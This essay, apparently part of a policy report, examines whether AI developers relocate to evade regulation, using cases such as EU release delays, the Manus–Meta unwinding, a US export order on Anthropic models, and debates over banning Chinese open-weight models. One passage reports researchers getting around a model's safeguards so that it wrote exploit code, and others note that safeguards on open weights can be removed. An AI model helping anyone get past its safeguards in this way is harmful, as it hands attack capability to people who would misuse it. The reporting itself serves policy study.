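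AI also has no exact equivalent of a port. An inspector can walk around a ship, and its hull number stays the same for life. An AI model has no such permanent mark, because anyone who obtains its weights can alter and rename it. Like the tanker that never docks, a dangerous model that a laboratory keeps for its own research may never reach a point where inspectors can check it.

A low average rate of relocation is less reassuring when an industry has only a few leading firms. If one steelmaker in fifty moves abroad, the rule still covers nearly all the pollution, but losing one of five leading AI laboratories would leave a much bigger gap. Late punishment is also a bigger problem for AI, because a $4.3 billion settlement after six years may be acceptable for money laundering but would be little use after a catastrophe. Port inspectors can act earlier, by holding an unsafe ship before its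 next voyage.

The pollution studies may be least reliable for predicting how AI developers would respond to strict rules. Most manufacturers stayed when pollution control was a small part of their costs, and testing AI models and reporting the results might be similarly cheap for a large developer. But a rule that delayed a model for a year or banned a type of research could cost far more than any of the environmental rules in these studies. The few industries that did face high costs mostly could not leave easily.

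## Whether AI companies have left, and who stopped them

Since 2023, governments in Europe, China and the United States have all restricted AI companies that could have moved elsewhere. The companies responded in four ways, which debates about relocation often confuse: withholding a product from a market, threatening to leave, changing their legal home, and moving their operations, meaning their staff and computers. A company that withholds a product loses some sales but can reverse the decision in a day, while moving a data centre takes years. A long list of withheld products is therefore weak evidence that companies are about to relocate.

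### Models that reached Europe late or not at all

The fullest count is in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit. The paper lists 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It shows whether each reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, and gives the most likely reason for any delay, judged from public sources.

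The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). The study has 68 cases in all, so a model held back in both places seems to count twice. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. On these figures, regulation held back about 7.5% of releases (56 out of a possible 750).

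Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially its limits on training with personal data. Features that handle images, sound or live video had more problems than text features. Meta had the highest rates of the four companies, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

Some delayed products have later reached the EU. In June 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator asked Meta to postpone training its models on European users' public posts. Meta agreed, and said it could not launch its assistant, Meta AI, in Europe without that material. Meta launched a text version in the EU in March 2025 and began training on the posts that May, after giving users a way to object. OpenAI's video generator, Sora, was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released it there the following month.

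A direct order can have the same result. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority told OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, as *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024) recounts. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it four weeks later after adding privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data, and an age check.

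A simple example shows why delays are more common than permanent withdrawals. Suppose a model would earn 10 a month in the EU. Making it comply in time for the American launch would cost 60, because engineers would have to drop other work, but doing so three months later would cost only 20. By waiting, the company loses 30 in sales and saves 40. If it never launched in the EU, it would save the remaining 20 but lose that much in sales within two more months.

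Britain kept most of the EU's data protection law after Brexit, so differences in the text of the rules can't easily explain the gap between 11% and 7%. GovAI thinks EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how the rules apply to language models. Language may also explain some of the gap, since a model built for Americans needs little adapting for British users.

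GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused any of the delays. But the act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so they covered only ten months of the data, and the EU could not yet enforce them. The study is good evidence about data protection law but provides little evidence about the AI Act, the law most often blamed for driving AI companies away.

The count also depends on what companies said in public. Euronews (2026) notes that technology companies increasingly cite EU rules as the main reason for late launches, and a company whose product isn't ready has an incentive to blame them too. The count also treats all releases alike, although some matter far more than others. The UK never had to wait for the leading model, whereas Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was the most capable model available. Developers,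 however, could use it from the first day.

The delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in the EU or the UK. They restricted several of their most sensitive models to selected organisations, but the study does not count this as a delay. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation is.

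Whether withholding defeats a rule depends on what the rule is for. If a government wants to keep an unsafe product away from its residents, withholding it achieves that. But a European whose posts are already in the training data gains nothing when Meta launches the model only in America. Withholding a model from Europe also does not stop an American user from attacking a European hospital with it.

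### After the EU could enforce the AI Act

The EU's powers to fine providers of general-purpose models were due to begin in August 2026. These providers must publish a summary of the data used to train each model. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, an early assessment of these summaries, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin found that many were vague about which models they covered. Google published one document for a whole family of models, even where it had trained them quite differently. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries, which often revealed important differences between models in the same family.

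The missing and vague summaries suggest that companies can stay in the market and comply badly, which is cheaper than leaving. A company can do this when it thinks the regulator is unlikely to act (a low p in the simple model). The remedy is then to inspect more often, not to make leaving harder. However, AIAL looked at only one duty, and companies may behave differently once the EU has fined someone.

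### OpenAI's two threats

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the single market, replied that there was no point in attempting blackmail. Two days after his original remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

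The EU did not drop its plans to regulate companies like OpenAI. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on developers of the large models that underlie other products, and the final act of 2024 imposed duties on every provider of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable. The act does not treat a general-purpose model as "high risk" in itself, as OpenAI wanted, but OpenAI had lobbied for this since 2022, well before Altman mentioned leaving. France, Germany and Italy also pressed for lighter rules in late 2023, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral.

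A clearer concession came three years later, in May 2026, when EU negotiators agreed to postpone the deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into other regulated products. According to the newsletter AI Central, they postponed the deadlines because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. Companies had complained about the deadlines, but OpenAI's threat, which it withdrew within two days, is unlikely to have caused the delay.

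OpenAI's second threat was less explicit. The company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its plan to restructure its for-profit business, which a charity controlled. In September 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if the state blocked the plan. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. In October both attorneys general allowed the restructuring on conditions that included keeping a safety committee under the charity's control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that OpenAI had also promised to stay in the state. Altman said he had told Bonta beforehand that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if California sued.

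It's hard to tell whether the reported discussions softened the terms. OpenAI had made its largest concession in May, when it gave up its plan to end the charity's control, but nobody knows what Bonta would have demanded from a company that could not move. Leaving might not have helped OpenAI much, because Bonta's authority came from the charity's assets in California, and moving an office to Texas would not obviously have ended it.

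Neither threat passes the test described earlier, because OpenAI had not spent or given up anything to make it believable. The promise to stay is more unusual. California cannot stop a company from leaving, but it could bargain for OpenAI to stay in return for something else the company wanted. If a court would enforce the promise, it raises OpenAI's exit cost. But California could not often repeat the arrangement, because few companies need such a large favour from their home state.

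### Manus moves to Singapore

The start-up Manus left China, but the Chinese government later reversed the company's sale to Meta. Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In March 2025 it launched an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports with little supervision. The following month the American venture capital firm Benchmark led an investment that valued the company at $500 million. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer and laid off staff in China.

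| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Manus announces its move from Beijing to Singapore |
| 29 December 2025 | Meta buys it for about $2 billion |
| 8 January 2026 | China's commerce ministry says it will review the deal |
| March 2026 | Chinese officials reportedly bar two founders from leaving the country |
| 27 April 2026 | China orders the parties to undo the purchase |
| 1 September 2026 | Manus resumes business as an independent company |

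American rules may have mattered as much as Chinese ones in Manus's decision to move to Singapore. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, points out that the United States largely bars investment in Chinese AI and restricts exports of advanced chips to China. A company in Singapore could hope to get both the investment and the chips. The US Treasury was reportedly examining Benchmark's investment in Manus, which predated the move. TikTok and the clothing retailer Shein had also set up in Singapore while under pressure from governments, but this did not end either company's difficulties.

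Chinese officials did not publicly object while Manus was only changing its address, but they acted once an American company had bought it. Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry's review covered export controls, technology transfer and overseas investment. Zhan Kai, a lawyer consulted by Caixin, thought that moving computer code to Singapore could itself have brought the company under the export rules. On that view, the technology remained subject to Chinese law because it had been developed in China.

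Chinese authorities also had power over the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, although they lived in Singapore. Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report based on three people with knowledge of the matter. According to that report, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, summoned the founders to Beijing in March. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. A month later the commission ordered the parties to unwind the purchase. Meta replied that the deal had complied fully with the law.

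By then Manus's employees had joined Meta's AI team, and investors including the Chinese technology group Tencent had received their money. Meta nevertheless began to separate the businesses. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta had blocked Manus from its data by June. Meta earned more than $18 billion from advertisers in China in 2024, which may have made it less willing to fight the order.

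Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought Manus back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). In August Manus deleted data that some users had generated since the day Meta bought it. The company said it had to satisfy regulators "in specific jurisdictions", according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Xiao, Ji and a third founder, Zhang Tao, took charge again on 1 September.

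Beijing reversed Manus's sale to Meta, but not necessarily its move out of China. In June Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). 晓静 (2026) observed in *Manus正式恢复独立运营，原创始团队继续领导公司* that when Manus announced its independence, it did not disclose its new ownership, its funding or how it had divided intellectual property with Meta. Meta's engineers also had months to learn from Manus's staff, and an order cannot undo whatever they learned.

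Leaving proved much harder for the founders of Manus than it had looked. The company had few physical assets, and moving quadrupled its price within eight months of the Benchmark investment. But Chinese officials could reach the founders in person, and several of the investors did most of their business in China. Singapore's government did not help them. It said that nothing in the affair had broken local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns, Caixin reported.

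Gordon cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing was considering requiring AI companies to get approval before taking American investment, and that it had already warned ByteDance and Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. He expects some Chinese founders to respond by starting their companies abroad. The record of relocations would then be misleading, because it would omit companies that started in a place like Singapore and never had to leave China.

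### Anthropic and the June 2026 export order

American officials have also shown how quickly they can restrict a developer. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cybersecurity. Three days later, the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees.

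Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it complied by switching both versions off worldwide. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) still objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had not followed a fair or transparent process.

Officials issued the order after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, not as a punishment for breaking a rule. The researchers had used this method to make the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. If the company's own assessment is right, the order did little to keep attackers from getting this capability.

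The case does show how a leading developer responds when its home government takes away something valuable. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. He complied when officials issued a legal order.

The legal basis was new and debatable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied on a 2018 law on emerging technologies and a regulation about foreign military intelligence. The law firm says the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill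 to give the department power to control such use, which suggests some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

One of Woodruff's readers doubted that export rules covered model weights at all. The government has now claimed much broader authority than that, but no court seems to have tested the claim. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the government lifted the order while the case was still pending.

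On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, and let foreign employees of Anthropic and those partners use it. On 30 June he removed the remaining export controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

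Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, at the price of rejecting more harmless requests for help with code. It also made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials early access to its most capable models, and to the safeguards on them;
- to report serious ways around its safeguards quickly;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
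- to work towards a common, voluntary security standard for the industry.

These terms outlast the 18-day order. Anthropic may have found them worth accepting for their own sake, since it says it already wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a proper law. Bove adds two commercial reasons for cooperating. The company relied heavily on federal contracts, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be difficult if investors thought the government might switch off its models at any time.

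After one order against one company, a government request was enough to delay another company's general release. On 26 June the second company, which Mayer Brown does not name, limited the release of new models to a small group of partners. It had already shown officials what the models could do.

### Austria's invitation

The European Commission criticized the order, arguing that the controls should not discriminate against Europe. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (reported in German in News.at's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026)). Austria's state secretary for digital affairs, Alexander Pröll, went further and wrote to Virkkunen proposing that the EU explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union".

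People who warn that AI companies will leave have this kind of host in mind, a government that offers a mobile company legal certainty, capital and customers just as the company's home government restricts it. But Pröll did not say whether he wanted a subsidiary, a shareholding or something else, and he accepted that people would doubt the idea was feasible. Virkkunen's office had not replied publicly by 29 June, according to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026). The United States lifted the order the next day. Anthropic has given no public sign of taking up the offer.

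Moving to Vienna would not have got Fable 5 back online. The order required a licence for any export of the models, so Anthropic could not lawfully have sent them to an Austrian subsidiary without permission from the department that had just restricted them. The order also barred foreign nationals from using the models, and more of the staff in Vienna would have been foreign nationals. Woodruff's argument about chips and money would have applied as well. At most, Austria's offer could have appealed to Anthropic as a way to protect models it had not yet trained from a future order.

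Suppose that keeping the two models offline costs Anthropic 1 a week and that moving abroad would cost 200. If the company expects to settle the dispute within a month, staying would cost it about 4, far less than moving. Moving would make sense only if the company expected to go almost four years without the models and the government allowed it to leave. Anthropic's decision to stay is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a permanent ban.

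### Data centres abroad

American companies have been moving computing capacity overseas for years, though rarely to escape safety rules. ifeng's *特朗普一句话，美国AI巨头集体慌了* (2026) lists some of the newer projects. OpenAI signed a letter of intent for a 500-megawatt data centre in Patagonia, with a planned investment of $25 billion. It also has projects in Norway and Malaysia. In September 2026 Anthropic leased a site in Queensland, Australia, with a planned capacity of 2.16 gigawatts, to run its Claude models from 2027.

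The companies have good commercial reasons to build abroad that would exist without any AI regulation. They want cheap power, short distances to customers and compliance with laws that require data to stay in a country. They also face opposition at home. In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, supported a permanent ban on data centres. But once a company has a large site in Australia, it has less to move if it later leaves, so its exit cost falls whether or not it built there for that reason.

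On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened to tax US companies that build data centres abroad. He told reporters that companies could still do so but would pay "a tremendous tax", according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026). He argued that China would otherwise take all the data centres, and said he would not allow a project in Finland to proceed. He also said he had not yet told his officials about the plan.

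Trump gave no rate, starting date or list of companies, and ifeng found no draft of the tax the following day. Washington seems to have taken no public step towards it since. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress. If Washington seriously wanted to stop a foreign data centre, it could more easily refuse to license exports of advanced chips, which it already has the power to do.

Even a vague threat can affect a company that has not started building. Suppose a foreign site would save it 30 compared with an American one, and the tax would cost 100. The company would still build abroad if it thought the tax had a 20% chance of happening, for an expected cost of 20, but not if it thought the chance was 40%, for an expected cost of 40. But a tax on new sites would not affect the capacity companies already have overseas unless Congress extended it to existing sites.

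Trump made the threat to keep jobs and the technological lead in the United States, not to make AI development safer. A tax with that purpose could still make later safety rules easier to enforce, because American inspectors could visit more of the computers. But a government that keeps companies at home for the sake of growth may be reluctant to restrain them.

### Cost and force

Companies have often withheld products, though much less often in 2026. They have sometimes talked about leaving, then dropped the subject. Moving a company's legal home to escape a government's rules is much rarer, at least among well-known developers. Many companies have added operations abroad, but no leading American laboratory has moved its main research out of the country.

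The largest American developers would lose customers, staff, chips and access to investors if they left, and the rules they faced up to 2026 were mostly cheap to obey. That is probably enough to explain why they have stayed. The US government has shown that it can restrict a model within hours, but it has not had to stop one of these companies from moving abroad, so its power to do that is untested. The companies may also have stayed partly because they expected the government to block them, but such an expectation leaves no record, and its effect can't be separated from that of the ordinary losses they would face by leaving.

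Manus was different because leaving was cheap and profitable, and the Chinese government needed force to reverse the sale. Small companies like Manus are the most mobile in the industry, so governments are most likely to need force against them. Beijing had means that many governments lack. American officials can freeze money and prosecute people for breaking export rules, but they cannot normally summon founders from Singapore for questioning and keep them in the country without charge. If an American start-up moved its people abroad before breaking any law, Washington would have to rely mainly on its influence over the company's chips, investors and customers.

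## Whether restrictions can follow open weights and banned users

Beijing could reverse Manus's sale because it had power over the founders and the investors. The same power would achieve much less against a model whose weights are public. A government could arrest the founders, fine the company and close its offices, but other people's copies would still work because they don't need the developer's servers or permission.

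Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall released weights and that users can get past the built-in safeguards. Customers can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, repair a weak safeguard, ban a user or withdraw the model. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes these options as "lost permanently" once the weights are out.

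A large enough fine can still deter a developer from publishing, but only if the government has power over that developer. Washington often doesn't. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, cites a finding by Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, that Chinese laboratories made the leading open model, by both size and ability, in nearly every month of 2026 up to August.

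### What a ban can still reach

People who want to use an open model need a place to download it and computers to run it on. Companies also have to consider their regulators and customers. A government can act on each of these.

| Target | What a government can do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own app and website | Block them, have stores remove the app, stop payments | Copies that other companies host |
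| Hosting companies | Forbid them to offer the model, or make them liable for breaches | Hosts abroad and private computers |
| Large commercial users | Bar the model from public contracts, or require disclosure | Individuals, small firms and unlabelled copies |
| Computing power to run the model | Make cloud providers check their customers | Anyone with enough hardware of their own |
| Future versions | Cut the developer off from chips and investors | Every version already published |

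Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes limits on apps and payments as effective, but notes that regulators can see little of what a company runs on its own machines. Companies also retrain open models on their own data, until it is hard to tell whether the result is still the Chinese model or a new American one.

A model's origin can easily go unnoticed, even in a well-known product. Anysphere, an American company, built the main model in its Cursor coding platform on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A company deliberately hiding a banned model could probably keep it secret for longer, which makes p, the chance of detection, low.

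Hardware limits individuals, because the best open models are too large for a home computer. But *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the best models from a year or less before. Control over data centres can therefore keep a given level of ability away from most individuals for about a year. A company or criminal group that can afford servers does not face this delay.

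### DeepSeek's app and Microsoft's deleted model

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025. Within days, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. Australia and Taiwan banned the app from government devices. In February, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea at the privacy regulator's request, and resumed them in April.

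By then Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 to their own cloud customers. The American search company Perplexity had published a version it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors forbid. In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that his company barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app, although it was selling access to the same model.

Microsoft's position was consistent if the worry was about data, because the app sends users' questions to China and Microsoft's copy does not. The regulators in Italy and South Korea were also mainly concerned with personal data, so removing the app gave them most of what they wanted. Removing it would have done almost nothing if their concern had been what R1 could help people do.

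A publisher that withdraws an open model can fail to remove it from circulation. In April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, then withdrew it about a day later because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Others had already downloaded it and soon reposted it, as its open licence allowed. Nobody thought WizardLM-2 especially dangerous, so hosting sites had little reason to help remove the copies. They might try harder with a model that could help someone make a weapon, which would at least keep it from casual users.

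### The American debate after Kimi K3

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an unusually large open model that came close to the best closed models at writing code. The release revived an argument in Washington over whether to bar Americans from using Chinese models at all.

US officials considered several measures in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. The Commerce Department looked at adding several laboratories to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations it names. It also drafted rules against Chinese open models using its supply-chain powers. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office discussed a public warning. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.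 Other officials blocked all of these plans because they did not want regulation to stifle innovation.

Some of those officials had left by the time Kimi K3 appeared. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put sanctions "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their competitors. Both sides had money at stake. A ban would remove cheap rivals to OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out those chips.

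One of Axios's sources said a ban was unnecessary, because procurement rules, the threat of listing and public pressure could persuade American companies to drop the Chinese models anyway. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had predicted something similar, and The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes his view that the government need only create enough risk that "every regulated enterprise backs off". He also warned that if the large cloud companies were scared off too, start-ups would turn to "sketchier providers".

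By September, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). But in November the Treasury and the White House's science office were discussing a rule that would make companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Two days after that story, the chairmen of two House committees published a report with 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). At the start of December, Americans in general were still free to use the models.

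This restraint had a diplomatic reason as well as a technical one. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. This is forbearance in the sense used earlier, except that the government feared another government's reaction rather than a company's departure. As a result, nobody has tested how well an American ban on these models would work.

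Putting a developer on the Entity List limits what it can buy but, unlike a ban on its models, does not stop Americans from using what it publishes. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was already on the list, yet the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes in its November report that American government testers judged a Zhipu model the best open model for cyber work released so far. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, runs Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in its business. The case doesn't prove that the listing had no effect, because Zhipu's models might have been better without it.

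### What a ban on use could achieve

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told CNBC that it was "ultimately impossible" to ban China's open models, as quoted on Slashdot. He is right that no law can remove every copy, but a ban could still serve some purposes.

Large American companies would probably obey restrictions on Chinese models, since giving up the models seems to hurt them much less than being caught breaking federal law would. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the House investigators that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each. It estimated that it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but could drop most of the others almost at once. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen models in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, but says that its AI work runs "overwhelmingly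 on US-origin models".

That would be enough if the government wanted to keep American businesses from becoming dependent on Chinese technology. Rules for federal contractors and power companies alone would cover many of the uses that worry the House chairmen. If the aim is to keep Americans' data out of China, a ban would add less, because Airbnb already runs the Chinese models it uses on servers in the United States.

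A ban would currently deprive Chinese developers of little revenue, since neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid them anything. This may change. Nolan relays a Reuters report that Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from hosting Kimi K3, and the House report describes new licences that require some large users to negotiate separate agreements. The more a developer depends on such income, the more it would lose from a ban on hosting its models.

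The argument that restrictions are futile is much stronger for criminal use. Suppose that a Chinese model saves a retailer 5 a year, and that the law sets a fine of 100 with a 10% chance of detection. The expected fine of 10 exceeds the saving, so the retailer changes models. A fraudster who gains 50 a year from the same model and faces the same expected fine will keep using it. A ban could also leave honest people less protected, because security staff use open models to find flaws in their own systems.

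*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for all models, wherever they come from. That would be fairer than a ban based on nationality, and it would catch dangerous American models too. But failing a test would have the same practical effect as a ban. The large American hosts would remove the model, and people who already had copies could keep using them.

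### How far open models trail closed ones

Overseers have some time before a new ability reaches people they cannot ban, because the most capable models are closed and open ones take some months to match them. Researchers measure this delay by checking how much earlier a closed model first matched an open model's test scores.

| Measurement | Open models | Ability | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, through most of 2025 | Leading models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
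| AISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | General | 177 days |

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) gives the October figure, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the December ones. The measurements use different tests, so the rise from AISI's 4–7 months to Epoch's 6–7 doesn't show that open models have fallen further behind. All of them put the delay between a few months and most of a year.

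In AISI's tests, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. But in a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. If it holds up, open models are further behind at carrying out a whole attack than at the separate skills involved.

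The delay also grows each day until a better open model is released. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, a closed model had reached the same score 64 days before. By 3 December, with no better open model released, the delay was 93 days. If a new leading open model appeared every 100 days, always 64 days behind on release, the delay would rise from 64 days to 164 before each new release reset it. The delay just after a major release can therefore be much shorter than the four-month average.

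Raschka compares open models only with publicly available closed ones, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A government with access to unreleased models can start preparing sooner than his figures suggest.

### What the delay is worth

AISI describes the delay before open models catch up with closed ones as "preparation time" for people who defend computer systems. Suppose a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw, and companies need five months to repair their most important systems. If open models catch up after seven months, the companies finish with two months to spare, but if they catch up after four, attackers have a month to exploit unrepaired systems.

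Anthropic tried to use this time in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to selected institutions so that they could find and fix flaws before others exploited them. Institutions in about 15 countries eventually took part, according to *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026). Defenders had about five months before September, when, according to the House report, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks on software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview.

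An overseer who keeps a closed model from attackers gains a few months, which may be enough to repair a hospital's computers. If defenders use that delay well, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) went too far when it argued in June that open models had made the dispute over restricting closed ones pointless. The delay helps little against a danger that nobody knows how to defend against, because the ability will spread before a defence is ready. It also does little for an overseer who hoped to punish a user permanently.

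Governments might be able to lengthen the delay by slowing the next open model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Such a rule can delay future models but does not affect the copies of Kimi K3 already in use.

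### When Italy lost ChatGPT

A government or a provider can also block a model's users without restricting the model itself. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT throughout Italy for four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the sudden block as a natural experiment in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*.

The study used the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days to cancel out anything that affected all of Europe. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks, and use of those tools, rose in Italy compared with a weighted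 average of other countries that had followed the same trend before the block.

The programmers' output recovered after about two days, which suggests that they found a way back to ChatGPT. But the search and usage figures cover Italy as a whole, so they cannot show whether these programmers used the tools. Some may have gone back to working as they had before ChatGPT, which was only four months old.

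A later paper by the same two economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), makes the 50% fall look less certain. It covers more than 36,000 GitHub users and measures both the quantity and quality of their work. Less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code for a short time after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. If losing ChatGPT helped some users, the block probably reduced average productivity by less than the first paper suggested, and in either case any large loss was brief.

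Programmers are better than most people at getting around restrictions, and many Italians probably did without ChatGPT for the month. The order also led OpenAI to make the privacy changes the regulator wanted. The company could not openly serve customers in Italy without complying, even though some of them could still get access.

### Online communities after a ban

Social media companies have banned far more users than AI companies have, and researchers have followed some of those users to their new sites. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) studies two communities that Reddit shut out and that moved to their own websites. r/The_Donald had about 790,000 subscribers when Reddit closed it in 2020. r/Incels had about 40,000 and was closed in 2017 for encouraging violence against women.

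The study compared posts from before and after each move to detect any sudden change at the time of Reddit's action. After the bans, both communities had significantly fewer posts, active users and newcomers, but the members who moved from r/The_Donald used more toxic language and showed more signs of radicalisation than before.

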